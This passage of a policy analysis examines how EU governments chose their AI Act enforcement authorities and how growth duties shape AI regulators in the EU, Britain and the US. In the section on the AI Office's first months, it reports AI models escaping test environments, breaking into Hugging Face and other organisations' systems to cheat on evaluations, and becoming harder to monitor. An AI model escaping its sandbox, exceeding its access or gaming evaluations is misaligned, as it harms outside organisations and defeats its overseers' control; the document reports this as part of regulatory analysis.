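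Gilardi argues that investors cannot undo their spending on cables and power stations, so they need assurance that politicians won't change the rules afterwards. An independent telecoms regulator reassures them because ministers cannot easily make it harsher. If a government gives AI enforcement to such an agency, the agency may be independent, but that independence may have been intended to protect investment, not users.

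Fear of losing office gives governments another reason to make a regulator independent. British Conservatives in the 1980s favoured independent regulators partly because a Labour government would find them harder to take over. The same motive could lead a lenient government to put AI under an independent but lenient agency before an election, so that its successors could not easily tighten enforcement. Gilardi found that regulators were more independent in countries where governments with different views often replaced one another. But a government that expects to return to power soon has less to gain, because the regulator's independence would limit its own control too.

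The evidence for these explanations is suggestive but incomplete. In an earlier study of 33 regulators, *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) explained a little under half of the variation in independence. He found that a country's economic openness had no effect, although the credibility theory implied that it should. Elgie and McMenamin (2005) found that France's independent authorities had more autonomy where markets were opening to competition and where policy was complex. Yet Gilardi (2007) found that fear of losing office was related in opposite ways to the independence of central banks and of regulators, which is hard for any single explanation to account for. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, Gilardi (2005) attributed part of the spread of independent regulators to imitation among governments and to the influence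 of the EU, neither of which requires a government to have a view about strictness.

### Competing for companies through mild enforcement

Governments that share a law cannot attract companies by changing its text, but they can enforce it leniently. Suppose two countries compete for an industry worth a total of 10, and each suffers harm worth 1 if it enforces strictly or 2 if it enforces leniently. If both are strict, each gets half the industry and a net gain of 4. If only one becomes lenient, it attracts companies until its share is worth 8, for a net gain of 6, and the strict country's net gain falls to 1. The strict country then becomes lenient too, and each ends up with a net gain of 3, less than the 4 it had when both were strict.

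The result depends on how easily companies move. If a country that relaxes enforcement on its own attracts companies worth only 0.5, it ends up with 5.5 − 2 = 3.5, less than the 4 it had, so neither country relaxes. For countries to relax, companies must also notice the mild enforcement and expect it to last, the harm must fall largely on other countries or on people who don't notice it, and no outside body can be ready to overrule the lenient authority.

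The longest record comes from American environmental law, where states enforce federal pollution rules and compete for investment. The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that a state will relax enforcement when its competitors are laxer but won't tighten it when they are stricter. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied air, water and hazardous waste enforcement from 1985 to 2000 and found that states did react to their competitors, but not in this one-sided way. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition helped to spread laws that forbid a state's agencies from being stricter than federal law requires.

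Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of enforcement on surface mining and air pollution in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, and found the asymmetric pattern that the 2007 study had not. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents, which suggests that states compete harder when they expect less federal intervention. Both studies covered air pollution, so the choice of industry cannot fully explain why they disagree, but the longer period may. The newer evidence favours the theory, though it concerns factories and mines, which bring many local jobs.

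In Europe, the GDPR leaves more room for this kind of competition than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, the location of a company's headquarters determines its lead authority, so a country can offer companies a lenient one. Under the AI Act, each national authority can act against systems on its own market, so a company based in a lenient country still faces the authorities wherever it sells. The AI Office also supervises the largest model developers wherever they are based. Lenient enforcement should therefore attract fewer companies under the AI Act, although a start-up might still prefer a country whose officials give friendly advice while it develops its product.

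Governments also have reasons to choose a strict regulator. A company that wants customers across the EU may value approval from a respected authority, much as some American banks chose the regulator they considered strictest. Public anger over a scandal can hurt a minister more than losing an investment. A government can also be strict with little political damage by telling companies that EU law left it no choice.

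### Evidence that would separate the explanations

These theories can all explain why a government appointed a particular regulator. They differ in what else an observer should find.

| Why the government chose | Stated reasons | Authorities with a strict record | Ministerial control | Budget | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted leniency from an ally | Innovation, low burdens on business | Passed over, even if qualified and willing | Strong, unless the ally is reliable | Little for investigations | Choice changes when the governing parties change |
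| It had to compromise with opponents of the law | Balance between interests | May get the job with reduced powers | Several bodies can delay or block decisions | Small | Late, after disputes over powers |
| It wanted expertise | Technical skill, knowledge of the sector | Appointed where the work fits their skills | No clear prediction | Enough to hire specialists | Early, so that staff can prepare |
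| It wanted to make a promise credible | Trust and stability | Preferred if the promise is to the public | Weak | Secure from yearly political bargaining | Before buyers or investors commit money |
| It competed with other countries | Attracting investment | Passed over or restrained | Strong | More for services to companies than for investigations | Follows rivals' decisions or companies' threats to leave |

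A government's stated reasons for choosing a regulator are the weakest evidence of its motive, because it can cite expertise whatever its motive is. How it treated authorities with a strict record is better evidence, especially if one of them had the necessary skills and publicly asked for the job. Even then, ministers may have rejected that authority because they thought it was overworked. A small budget could result from general spending cuts, and a late appointment could result from a dispute within the coalition as easily as from a wish to postpone enforcement.

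A government's motive is easier to infer from several choices together than from one. If a government passes over a qualified and willing authority with a strict record, keeps the chosen regulator under a minister and gives it few investigators, it is probably not seeking expertise or credibility. These choices would still not show whether ministers themselves preferred leniency, gave in to lobbying, as capture theory would suggest, or feared losing companies to a neighbouring country. Timing can help identify that last motive. A government that changed its choice soon after a neighbouring country appointed a milder regulator, without a change of ministers or new lobbying at home, probably did so to compete.

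## How European governments chose their AI Act authorities

All 27 EU governments had to assign the same AI Act enforcement duties by 2 August 2025. Each could have put its data protection authority (DPA) in charge, but nearly all preferred another body, and only Luxembourg plans to make its DPA the sole lead. Governments that passed over their DPAs may have wanted lenient enforcement, or they may have had more ordinary motives.

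### The lead authority in each country

A country may divide enforcement among many agencies, so the table sorts countries by their single point of contact, or by the body the government intends for that role. The categories describe what the body did before it took on AI. Most entries come from a list by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, and are current as of 17 June 2026. Germany's entry reflects the law it passed in July.

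| Earlier mission of the lead authority | In law or formally appointed | Proposed, announced or expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Slovenia | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania, Sweden | 11 |
| Digital agency | Denmark (banned practices only), Malta | Slovakia | 3 |
| Business or enterprise minister | Hungary, Ireland | – | 2 |
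| Consumer protection authority | – | France, Latvia | 2 |
| New AI body | – | Poland, Spain | 2 |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | – | 1 |
| Digital infrastructure inspectorate | – | Netherlands | 1 |
| Data protection authority | – | Luxembourg | 1 |
| No lead authority in view | – | Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece | 4 |

In 11 of the 23 countries where a lead authority can be identified, it is a communications regulator. A looser definition would include the Dutch inspectorate, which also supervises telecoms networks, and bring the total to 12. Norway, which is outside the EU but preparing to apply the Act, has also chosen its communications authority. Several of these regulators also oversee other sectors, such as transport in Finland and electricity, gas, post and railways in Germany.

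Only ten of the 27 choices are settled. Austria's and Belgium's are the least certain of the rest. Austria has so far set up only an AI help desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which a 2023 government plan described as a future enforcer. Belgium's choice is based on a coalition agreement.

By August 2026, Denmark had chosen authorities to enforce the AI Act's bans but not other parts of the Act. Reports therefore conflict, with the Future of Life Institute counting the country's authorities as settled and B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reporting that month that the government was still working on the appointments. Retsinformation's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) names three authorities, and *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Stage Olsen, 2025), the minister's statement introducing the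 law, describes it as a framework for supervising banned AI. The Agency for Digital Government enforces five of the Act's eight original bans, including the ban on emotion recognition at work, and the data protection authority and the court administration cover the others.

A second Danish bill, covering the rest of the Act, lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026, so the rules on chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August without a Danish authority to enforce them. In September the agency announced that it had finished its first inspections under the Act's bans, including inspections of telemarketing firms (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

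The European Commission's official list of authorities lags behind national law. In March 2026 it had no entry for Finland or Denmark, whose laws were already in force, and it marked Slovenia's choice as pending, although the Slovenian law had taken effect in November 2025. But it listed Latvia's consumer authority without marking it as pending, although the Future of Life Institute traced that choice only to a ministry's report.

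*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 30 countries in September, including three outside the EU, and found that two-thirds spread enforcement over several existing agencies. It classed the Netherlands among the countries that rely mainly on one body, in this case the data protection authority. But the Dutch draft law of April 2026, which is a better guide, proposes ten authorities, with the infrastructure inspectorate as contact point.

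### The data protection authorities' bid

In July 2024, two weeks before the Act entered into force, the European Data Protection Board, which represents DPAs, urged governments to appoint them as market surveillance authorities. It cited their "experience and expertise in dealing with the impact of AI" on fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities*. Heise online's *EU data protectionists want to take control of the AI regulation* reports that Germany's DPAs had already made a similar request.

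This bid matters because passing over a qualified and willing authority is one sign that a government wants lenient enforcement. But the Board had argued that DPAs were best placed only for certain cases under the Act, so a government that puts its DPA in charge of police AI systems and its telecoms regulator in charge of the rest has granted much of the request.

The 2025 study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* examined the plans of 14 countries shortly before the deadline for designating authorities. Many of the plans gave data protection authorities (DPAs) a role, mostly as market surveillance authorities, but some left them out. The study drew on draft laws and reports, two of which the governments concerned had not endorsed. By June 2026, Denmark and Malta had given their DPAs a share of enforcement, and Dutch and Slovak draft laws proposed the same.

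EU lawmakers chose a data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, to enforce the Act against the EU's own institutions, which it can fine. The choice is some evidence that a privacy regulator is suited to enforcing the Act, although an authority that checks how offices use AI needs less knowledge of product testing than one that supervises manufacturers.

### Why Germany rejected its data protection authorities

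The German government published its reasons for rejecting DPAs, which makes its choice the easiest to examine. The dispute was mainly about Article 74(8) of the Act, which covers high-risk AI for police work, border control, courts and elections. For these systems, a country must appoint either its DPA or another authority that meets the conditions of a 2016 EU directive on police data. These include complete independence, a separate public budget and members with expertise in data protection.

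According to heise online's *AI regulation*, Germany's previous government had already intended to give most AI supervision to the Federal Network Agency. In September 2025 the new digital ministry proposed that an independent chamber inside the agency also supervise AI systems used by the police, border authorities and courts.

The government defended this plan in the memorandum to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Deutscher Bundestag, March 2026). It had considered a single authority for all AI systems but thought setting one up would take too long to meet the EU's deadline, which had passed seven months before parliament printed the bill. It also rejected leaving all supervision to the 16 federal states because it wanted the rules applied uniformly.

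The government argued against choosing the federal data protection commissioner for the Article 74(8) systems, though it had named the commissioner as a possible choice. It wrote that companies and public bodies might not know which authority to deal with, and that several authorities would compete for the few available AI specialists and each have to build up its own expertise. It added that DPAs might interpret the Act differently from the network agency because they focus "primarily" on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. Besides protecting those rights, the government wrote, the Act aims above all to create uniform market rules and legal certainty to promote innovation.

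This last argument depends on the assumption that an agency's mission shapes how it applies the law. An authority that gives more weight to rights and less to innovation will probably object to more systems, so the government came close to stating a preference for milder enforcement, though it did not write that DPAs would be too strict.

The wish for consistency doesn't fully explain the choice, because the same bill divides enforcement among the financial supervisor, existing product-safety authorities, media regulators and state bodies. The bill also sets up a coordination centre at the network agency to keep their interpretations consistent, and that centre could have coordinated with a DPA too. The argument about scarce staff is sounder, but the government still expected the network agency to need outside experts, because its staff often had broad knowledge rather than expertise in particular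 areas of AI.

The bill provided for 43 posts at the agency and costs of about €13.5 million in 2026. It gave the federal data protection commissioner about €1 million a year, mainly to coordinate with the agency.

### The privacy authorities' objections

The state DPAs (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) protested in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025). Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, accused the ministry of excluding the authorities precisely because they protect fundamental rights. She called this protection "not a flaw but a democratic necessity". The state DPAs wanted to supervise AI only in the sensitive areas that, in their view, EU law had already assigned to them.

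In October 2025 the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state DPAs, argued in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) that lawmakers had allowed "another authority" only for countries where a separate body already supervised police data. The recital that explains the rule mentions powers the authorities received under the 2016 directive, which suggests that they already had them. The conference also warned of duplication, since DPAs would still check the same police systems under data protection law.

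The government has a reasonable reply in the wording of Article 74(8), which allows any authority appointed under the same conditions and doesn't require that authority to exist already. Danish officials read it the same way in a document published by the Danish parliament.

It is less clear whether the chamber meets those conditions. Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) doubted that it does in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*. They thought the chamber might be only a committee within an agency, noted that it might lack its own public budget, and found no legal requirement that its members know data protection law. They welcomed the network agency's general role but would have given the federal commissioner oversight of police and border AI, because they thought rights should outweigh innovation there.

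The federal commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, had not joined the states' protest. In BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), she called the government's description of DPAs a problematic generalisation and pointed out that the Act uses their high level of independence as its benchmark for the most sensitive uses. But she asked mainly for clearer rules on cooperation, such as binding guidelines from DPAs on privacy questions, not for the job itself.

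### What the German law provides

Parliament kept the chamber in the law of 22 July 2026, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The chamber consists of the network agency's president and vice-presidents, who decide by majority, accept no instructions and report to parliament every year. It uses the agency's staff and money, and the law does not require its members to have data protection expertise, so Braun and colleagues' objections still largely apply. Market surveillance authorities must involve DPAs when a case affects data protection, but the law does not include the commissioner's binding guidelines.

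The DPAs did win one change to the 2025 draft, which had put the network agency in charge of state authorities' use of AI. The DPAs considered this unconstitutional. Under the final law, each state names its own authority for AI used by its public bodies. Most German police officers work for the states, so a state can still appoint its DPA to check how its police use facial recognition. The chamber supervises federal bodies, such as the Federal Police, and the companies that sell these systems.

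Other provisions limit how strict any of these authorities can be with the state. None may fine a public body, though choosing the DPAs would not have changed this, because German data protection law has a similar exemption. The network agency also needs the finance ministry's consent to act against federal tax offices. If the two cannot agree in time, the case passes to the ministry.

Outside the chamber, the network agency is less independent. The bill describes its AI work as subject to the digital ministry's *Fachaufsicht*, a form of supervision that normally lets a German ministry give instructions on the substance of a case. The Act's requirement of independent enforcement should restrain the ministry. Even so, a DPA would have been much harder to influence in a case like the lorry cameras.

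The evidence for a wish for leniency is therefore stronger in Germany than in most countries, but it is mixed. The network agency kept its general role after a change of government, which suggests an administrative preference more than one party's politics. The new government added the chamber, which brought the argument about fundamental rights. Business approved, and Verena Pausder, chair of the German Startup Association, wanted strong central supervision instead of a "federal confusion of competencies". The government stated in its memorandum that no interest group's submission had substantially determined the bill. Industry's approval does not show capture by the standard of Carpenter and Moss, who require evidence that lobbying changed the decision.

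### Ministers, government agencies and shared models

Hungary's government kept the most direct control. A 2025 decree made the Minister for Enterprise Development both the market surveillance authority and the contact point. The data protection authority is listed only among the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which cannot issue fines under the Act. Because a minister is not legally independent of the government, this choice is consistent with wanting to control enforcement, whether to make it strict or lenient.

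Ireland also has a minister as its contact point, but 15 existing bodies enforce the Act, including the Data Protection Commission. In September 2025 the government cited this arrangement as proof that Ireland was among the few states fully prepared, Euronews (2025) reported. The government planned to open a National AI Office by 2 August 2026, which would coordinate the 15 bodies and replace the minister as contact point. Ministers therefore have more control over coordination than over the enforcing bodies, and they cannot instruct the Data Protection Commission.

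Italy fits the leniency hypothesis best. Its DPA, the Garante, has acted faster against AI products than any other in Europe. Yet the Italian law that took effect in October 2025 gave market surveillance to a government agency, the National Cybersecurity Agency, and made another government agency the notifying authority. A cybersecurity agency's technical skills are relevant to only part of the Act and help little in judging whether an exam-scoring system is fair.

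However, the Garante and every other DPA keep all their GDPR powers, which the Garante used to ban DeepSeek. A government that gives AI Act enforcement to a milder agency can prevent a second set of fines, but it can't protect an AI company from the privacy authority. This reduces what a government could gain by choosing a lenient regulator.

Spain and Poland chose to create new bodies. Spain founded its AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act was final, as an autonomous agency attached to the digital ministry. By June 2026, a law to complete Spain's enforcement system was still a draft. That month, Poland's lower house voted to create a Commission on the Development and Safety of AI. A new body has no enforcement record, so ministers who want leniency have to seek it through appointments, budget and instructions. Spain's early start is more typical of a government that wants time to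 build expertise than of one that wants leniency.

France plans to coordinate many existing authorities through its directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes France's long delay to reported difficulty in dividing powers among them. This arrangement may therefore reflect bargaining between agencies, as Moe would expect, more than anyone's preference for how strict enforcement should be.

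Under the Dutch draft, the DPA and the infrastructure inspectorate would together coordinate the other eight authorities, with the inspectorate as the official contact point. The two had jointly recommended an integrated approach to supervision. Giving the DPA such a prominent role is hard to reconcile with an attempt to keep privacy officials away from AI.

In 2024 a member of the Danish parliament asked how the government's choice of an agency under a ministry fitted the AI Act's requirement of independence. In a written answer published by the parliament, the government replied that only a few of the Act's provisions require the same independence as the GDPR does. This reading is correct and shows that the Act allowed the choice, but it doesn't explain why the government made it.

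### Whether governments avoided strict authorities

If governments passed over DPAs because they feared strictness, they should have done so most often where the DPA had a strict record. The table compares 13 countries. "Active" DPAs issued at least 30 GDPR fines in 2025 or, in Italy's case, banned several AI products. "Quiet" DPAs issued ten or fewer or, in Luxembourg's case, have imposed one very large fine and otherwise only small ones.

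| DPA's record | DPA leads or shares the coordination | Another body leads |
|---|---|---|
| Active | – | France, Italy, Poland, Slovakia, Spain |
| Quiet | Luxembourg, Netherlands | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Portugal, Sweden |

Both coordinating roles went to quiet DPAs, as the leniency hypothesis predicts. But if the two roles were assigned at random among these 13 countries' DPAs, both would go to quiet ones about 36% of the time (28 of 78 possible pairs). The result also depends on how strictness is measured. Ireland and Luxembourg have two of the highest fine totals in Europe. If their DPAs counted as strict, one of seven strict DPAs and one of six quiet DPAs would have a coordinating role, which is nearly the same share.

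Governments also passed over six of the eight quiet DPAs. Portugal's DPA issued two fines in 2025, so fear of its enforcement record can hardly explain why the government preferred the communications regulator. If Portuguese ministers wanted leniency, they must have judged DPAs as a type or believed that even a quiet DPA would be stricter than the alternative. The German memorandum judges DPAs as a type, without mentioning how often they issue fines.

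A wish for political control also does not easily explain why governments preferred communications regulators, because telecoms regulators had far more formal independence than many others in Gilardi's study. A government that wanted to steer AI enforcement would do better to choose a ministry, as Hungary did. But the German case shows that an agency's independence in one field may not extend to its AI work.

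### The argument that privacy authorities would enforce too strictly

Supporters of the German choice have a serious argument that doesn't depend on wanting lax enforcement. An agency with one mission may neglect a law's other goals, as Biber's work on agencies with several goals suggests. Officials who answer for privacy get blamed for approving an intrusive system, but hardly ever for keeping a useful medical tool off the market. If the AI Act is meant both to protect people and to help useful products spread, a DPA might reject systems that lawmakers wanted to allow.

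Kamp and her colleagues replied that DPAs have always had to weigh privacy against other rights, including the freedoms of science and business. The DPAs' enforcement record partly supports this, since they rarely fine anyone, and those in Ireland and Britain favour engagement and persuasion. Over-enforcement is more plausible for Italy's Garante, which banned ChatGPT before it had finished investigating. But OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, with changes that most users would probably welcome.

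This evidence concerns fines and bans, but a DPA could also be too strict without fining anyone, for example by interpreting a high-risk rule so broadly that small companies give up. Nobody can test this yet, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Product safety, existing staff and delay

The AI Act's legal form is the strongest alternative explanation. Lawmakers modelled the Act on EU product-safety law, under which market surveillance authorities check goods such as machinery, toys and radio equipment. The authority that already checks a product is the natural enforcer for any AI inside it. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* argues on this basis that no single authority could supervise AI in all cases. Communications regulators fit this system better than DPAs do. For example, heise online reports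 that the German network agency was already partly a classic market surveillance authority.

Even Germany's DPAs described the Act as product-safety law when they argued that the states should enforce it. But product-safety logic explains governments' general choice of authority better than their choice for police and border AI. Product-safety inspectors have no experience with predictive policing, and Article 74(8) names DPAs as the first option for these systems. Giving a DPA only these systems would therefore follow product-safety logic closely. That logic does not explain why a government would remove even these systems from its DPA, as Germany's did at federal level.

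Staff availability is another ordinary motive. The 2025 study of 14 countries found that governments mostly used existing institutions instead of founding new ones. This saves money and time, and a small country such as Cyprus may have few agencies able to take on the work. Those savings don't explain why so many governments chose the communications regulator over the DPA, since both already existed. But DPAs in many countries were short of staff for their GDPR work, so some ministers may have considered them overloaded.

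Some governments may also have delayed appointing an authority because enforcement is mildest where none exists. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 21 countries had not submitted an implementing law a week before the deadline. It lists more innocent causes, including disputes between agencies, slow legislatures and, in Germany, an early election. Denmark's second bill also fell because of an election. Governments had less reason to hurry once the EU postponed the high-risk rules, and by October 2026 only one of the technical standards for those rules was ready, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

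The delay drew criticism, including from industry. In Denmark, Andreas Holbak Espersen of the employers' organisation Dansk Industri complained that companies had to obey rules with no authority to advise them. Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, objected that someone who spots an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a country that fails to appoint an authority, so a government that delays on purpose risks a case before the EU's top court.

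## AI regulators that are also told to promote AI or economic growth

After choosing a regulator, politicians can change how strictly it enforces the rules by adding a duty, replacing its leaders or cutting its staff. The EU, Britain, the United States and South Korea have all told bodies that deal with AI companies to also support innovation, investment or growth. The multitask theory predicts that officials will police companies less if they get more credit for promoting AI or growth, and these four cases offer some early evidence on this.

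### An enforcer inside the European Commission

The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 inside its digital department, which drafts EU technology law and funds European AI research and computing. The office took on both kinds of work. In the structure the Commission announced that May, one unit handles AI safety and another handles regulation and compliance, while others support robotics research, innovation and socially useful AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November meeting at which the office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on both its enforcement and its innovation work.

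The AI Office has no formal independence from the rest of the Commission. Its head is a Commission official, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is responsible both for enforcing the AI Act and for strengthening European technology companies. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from governments, so a French minister cannot order the office to spare a French company. The office has no similar protection against a commissioner or Commission president who thinks a case would hurt European industry.

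The Commission has a similar combined role in competition and platform law, and it still imposes very large fines. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press story from the end of July, reports billions of euros in fines on large technology companies within a week, alongside record investment in AI infrastructure. But the Commission's promotional duty mainly concerns European companies, and the largest technology companies are American. If the two duties conflict, the clearest sign would be the office treating a European developer, such as France's Mistral, more mildly than OpenAI or Google for a similar breach. The office has not enforced the Act long enough to allow that comparison.

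The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). McNeil reported three days later that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a late September New York Times article that put the AI safety unit at about 40 people. These counts may overlap. In 2024, the Commission planned to have 140 staff across all of the office's work.

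The Digital Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose makers also built the underlying model, so the office is now responsible for ChatGPT as a product as well as for the model behind it. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which another Commission team enforces. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments. The procedure for the office's cases against AI systems was still a draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute asked for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

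### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, calls supervision during that period very cooperative. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

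The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after it gained these powers. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said some of the most advanced developers had to describe how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation.

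Virkkunen also told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Ireland's Data Protection Commission deals with AI companies in much the same way. Outsiders can't tell whether a company avoided a formal request because it had answered the questions or because it had good relations with officials.

The first hard test came from events just before the new powers began. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet through an undiscovered flaw in another company's software and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during testing.

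OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but it filed no official report about a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming this and adding that the office was in contact with the company. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it does not clearly define how serious an incident must be to qualify.

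In October Virkkunen announced that the office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, reports that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents. The office sent them after it found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

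The office's powers over such incidents are legally uncertain. The New York Times article that Uuk cited called the Hugging Face breach a murky area, since the Act generally exempts testing before release. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that a provider's duty to reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A slow start could therefore reflect legal caution as much as a wish to protect the industry.

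Critics in the European Parliament have different complaints about enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the Parliament, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. In November several non-profit groups, along with two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about themselves.

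The Commission had already rejected this kind of criticism before Voss spoke. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He told AI providers to "get their house in order". A week later another spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Regnier was describing the Commission's powers more than their use, because the office had so far only asked questions.

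The office's promotional duty did not stop it from moving from informal talks to formal requests within three weeks of gaining its powers. It is not yet clear whether that duty affects harder decisions, such as whether to fine a company or restrict a profitable model. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because of the economic cost if other countries did not follow.

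### Growth and innovation duties in Britain

Britain's Deregulation Act 2015 requires many regulators to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. This growth duty took effect for most of them, including the Information Commissioner, in 2017, and for Ofcom and the energy and water regulators in 2024. It is weaker than an order to promote an industry, because officials must consider growth but can decide that something else matters more. Under the government's guidance, growth does not override their duties to protect the public.

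Ministers have also pressed regulators more directly. In December 2024 Prime Minister Keir Starmer and two of his ministers wrote to the main regulators to ask for ideas to raise growth. On 21 January 2025 the government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. That May it issued a "strategic steer" that asked the CMA to support economic growth, the government's overriding priority. The CMA must consider the steer but does not have to follow it. The CMA also planned to cut about a tenth of its staff.

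The CMA is a useful case because ministers changed its leadership and the political signals it received but kept its statutory task, which is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers.

In 2024, when Bokkerink was chair, the CMA closed four reviews of AI partnerships. It cleared Microsoft's partnership with Inflection and decided that Microsoft's with Mistral, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, were outside its merger powers. In March 2025, six weeks after Gurr replaced him, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was outside its powers too. The change of chair is not needed to explain the OpenAI decision, even though Gurr used to work for a large technology company and the decision looks like a favour to one when seen alone, because the CMA had reached the same kind of result in all four earlier reviews.

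The CMA's later decisions were mixed. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to impose rules on the company's conduct. The designation covers Google's AI-written search summaries. The CMA had opened that investigation a week before Bokkerink left, under powers that took effect on 1 January 2025. In July 2025 an independent inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider the same step for the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, on which many AI companies depend, but the CMA postponed that decision to 2026.

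The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the Information Commissioner a new written duty, with the main objective of securing an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promoting public trust in how organisations use it. In pursuing that objective, the regulator must also have regard to innovation, competition, crime prevention, national security and the particular vulnerability of children. These provisions took effect in August 2025. The Act also replaces the single commissioner with a board, and ministers help to choose its chair and other non-executive members. An earlier bill would have let ministers set the regulator's strategic priorities, but the government that came to power in 2024 left this power out.

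The Information Commissioner's fines did not fall after the innovation duty took effect. Two months later, the Commissioner fined Capita £14 million, more than a fifth of Decision Marketing's total for fines since 2018. But the data breach dated from 2023, and the investigation began long before the duty. The Commissioner had first proposed a fine of £45 million and reduced it after Capita made its case and agreed to settle. The investigation of Grok's images, which began in February 2026, is a better test of the duty's effect because the duty covers all of it.

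The Commissioner was also cautious about enforcement before the innovation duty. Sivan-Sevilla's survey of 2019 and 2020 found a preference for persuasion, and in 2022 the Commissioner began to avoid fining public bodies except in the most serious cases. If British enforcement stays mild, the new duty may reflect existing habits more than it causes them.

### The United States: a renamed institute and a reopened order

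The US AI Safety Institute was a small testing body within the Department of Commerce and never had the power to punish anyone. The Biden administration founded it in late 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Lutnick changed the centre's remit as well as its name. The centre would be the industry's main contact in the federal government for voluntary tests and standards, and would concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome to American technology. This last duty is promotional because it serves American companies abroad.

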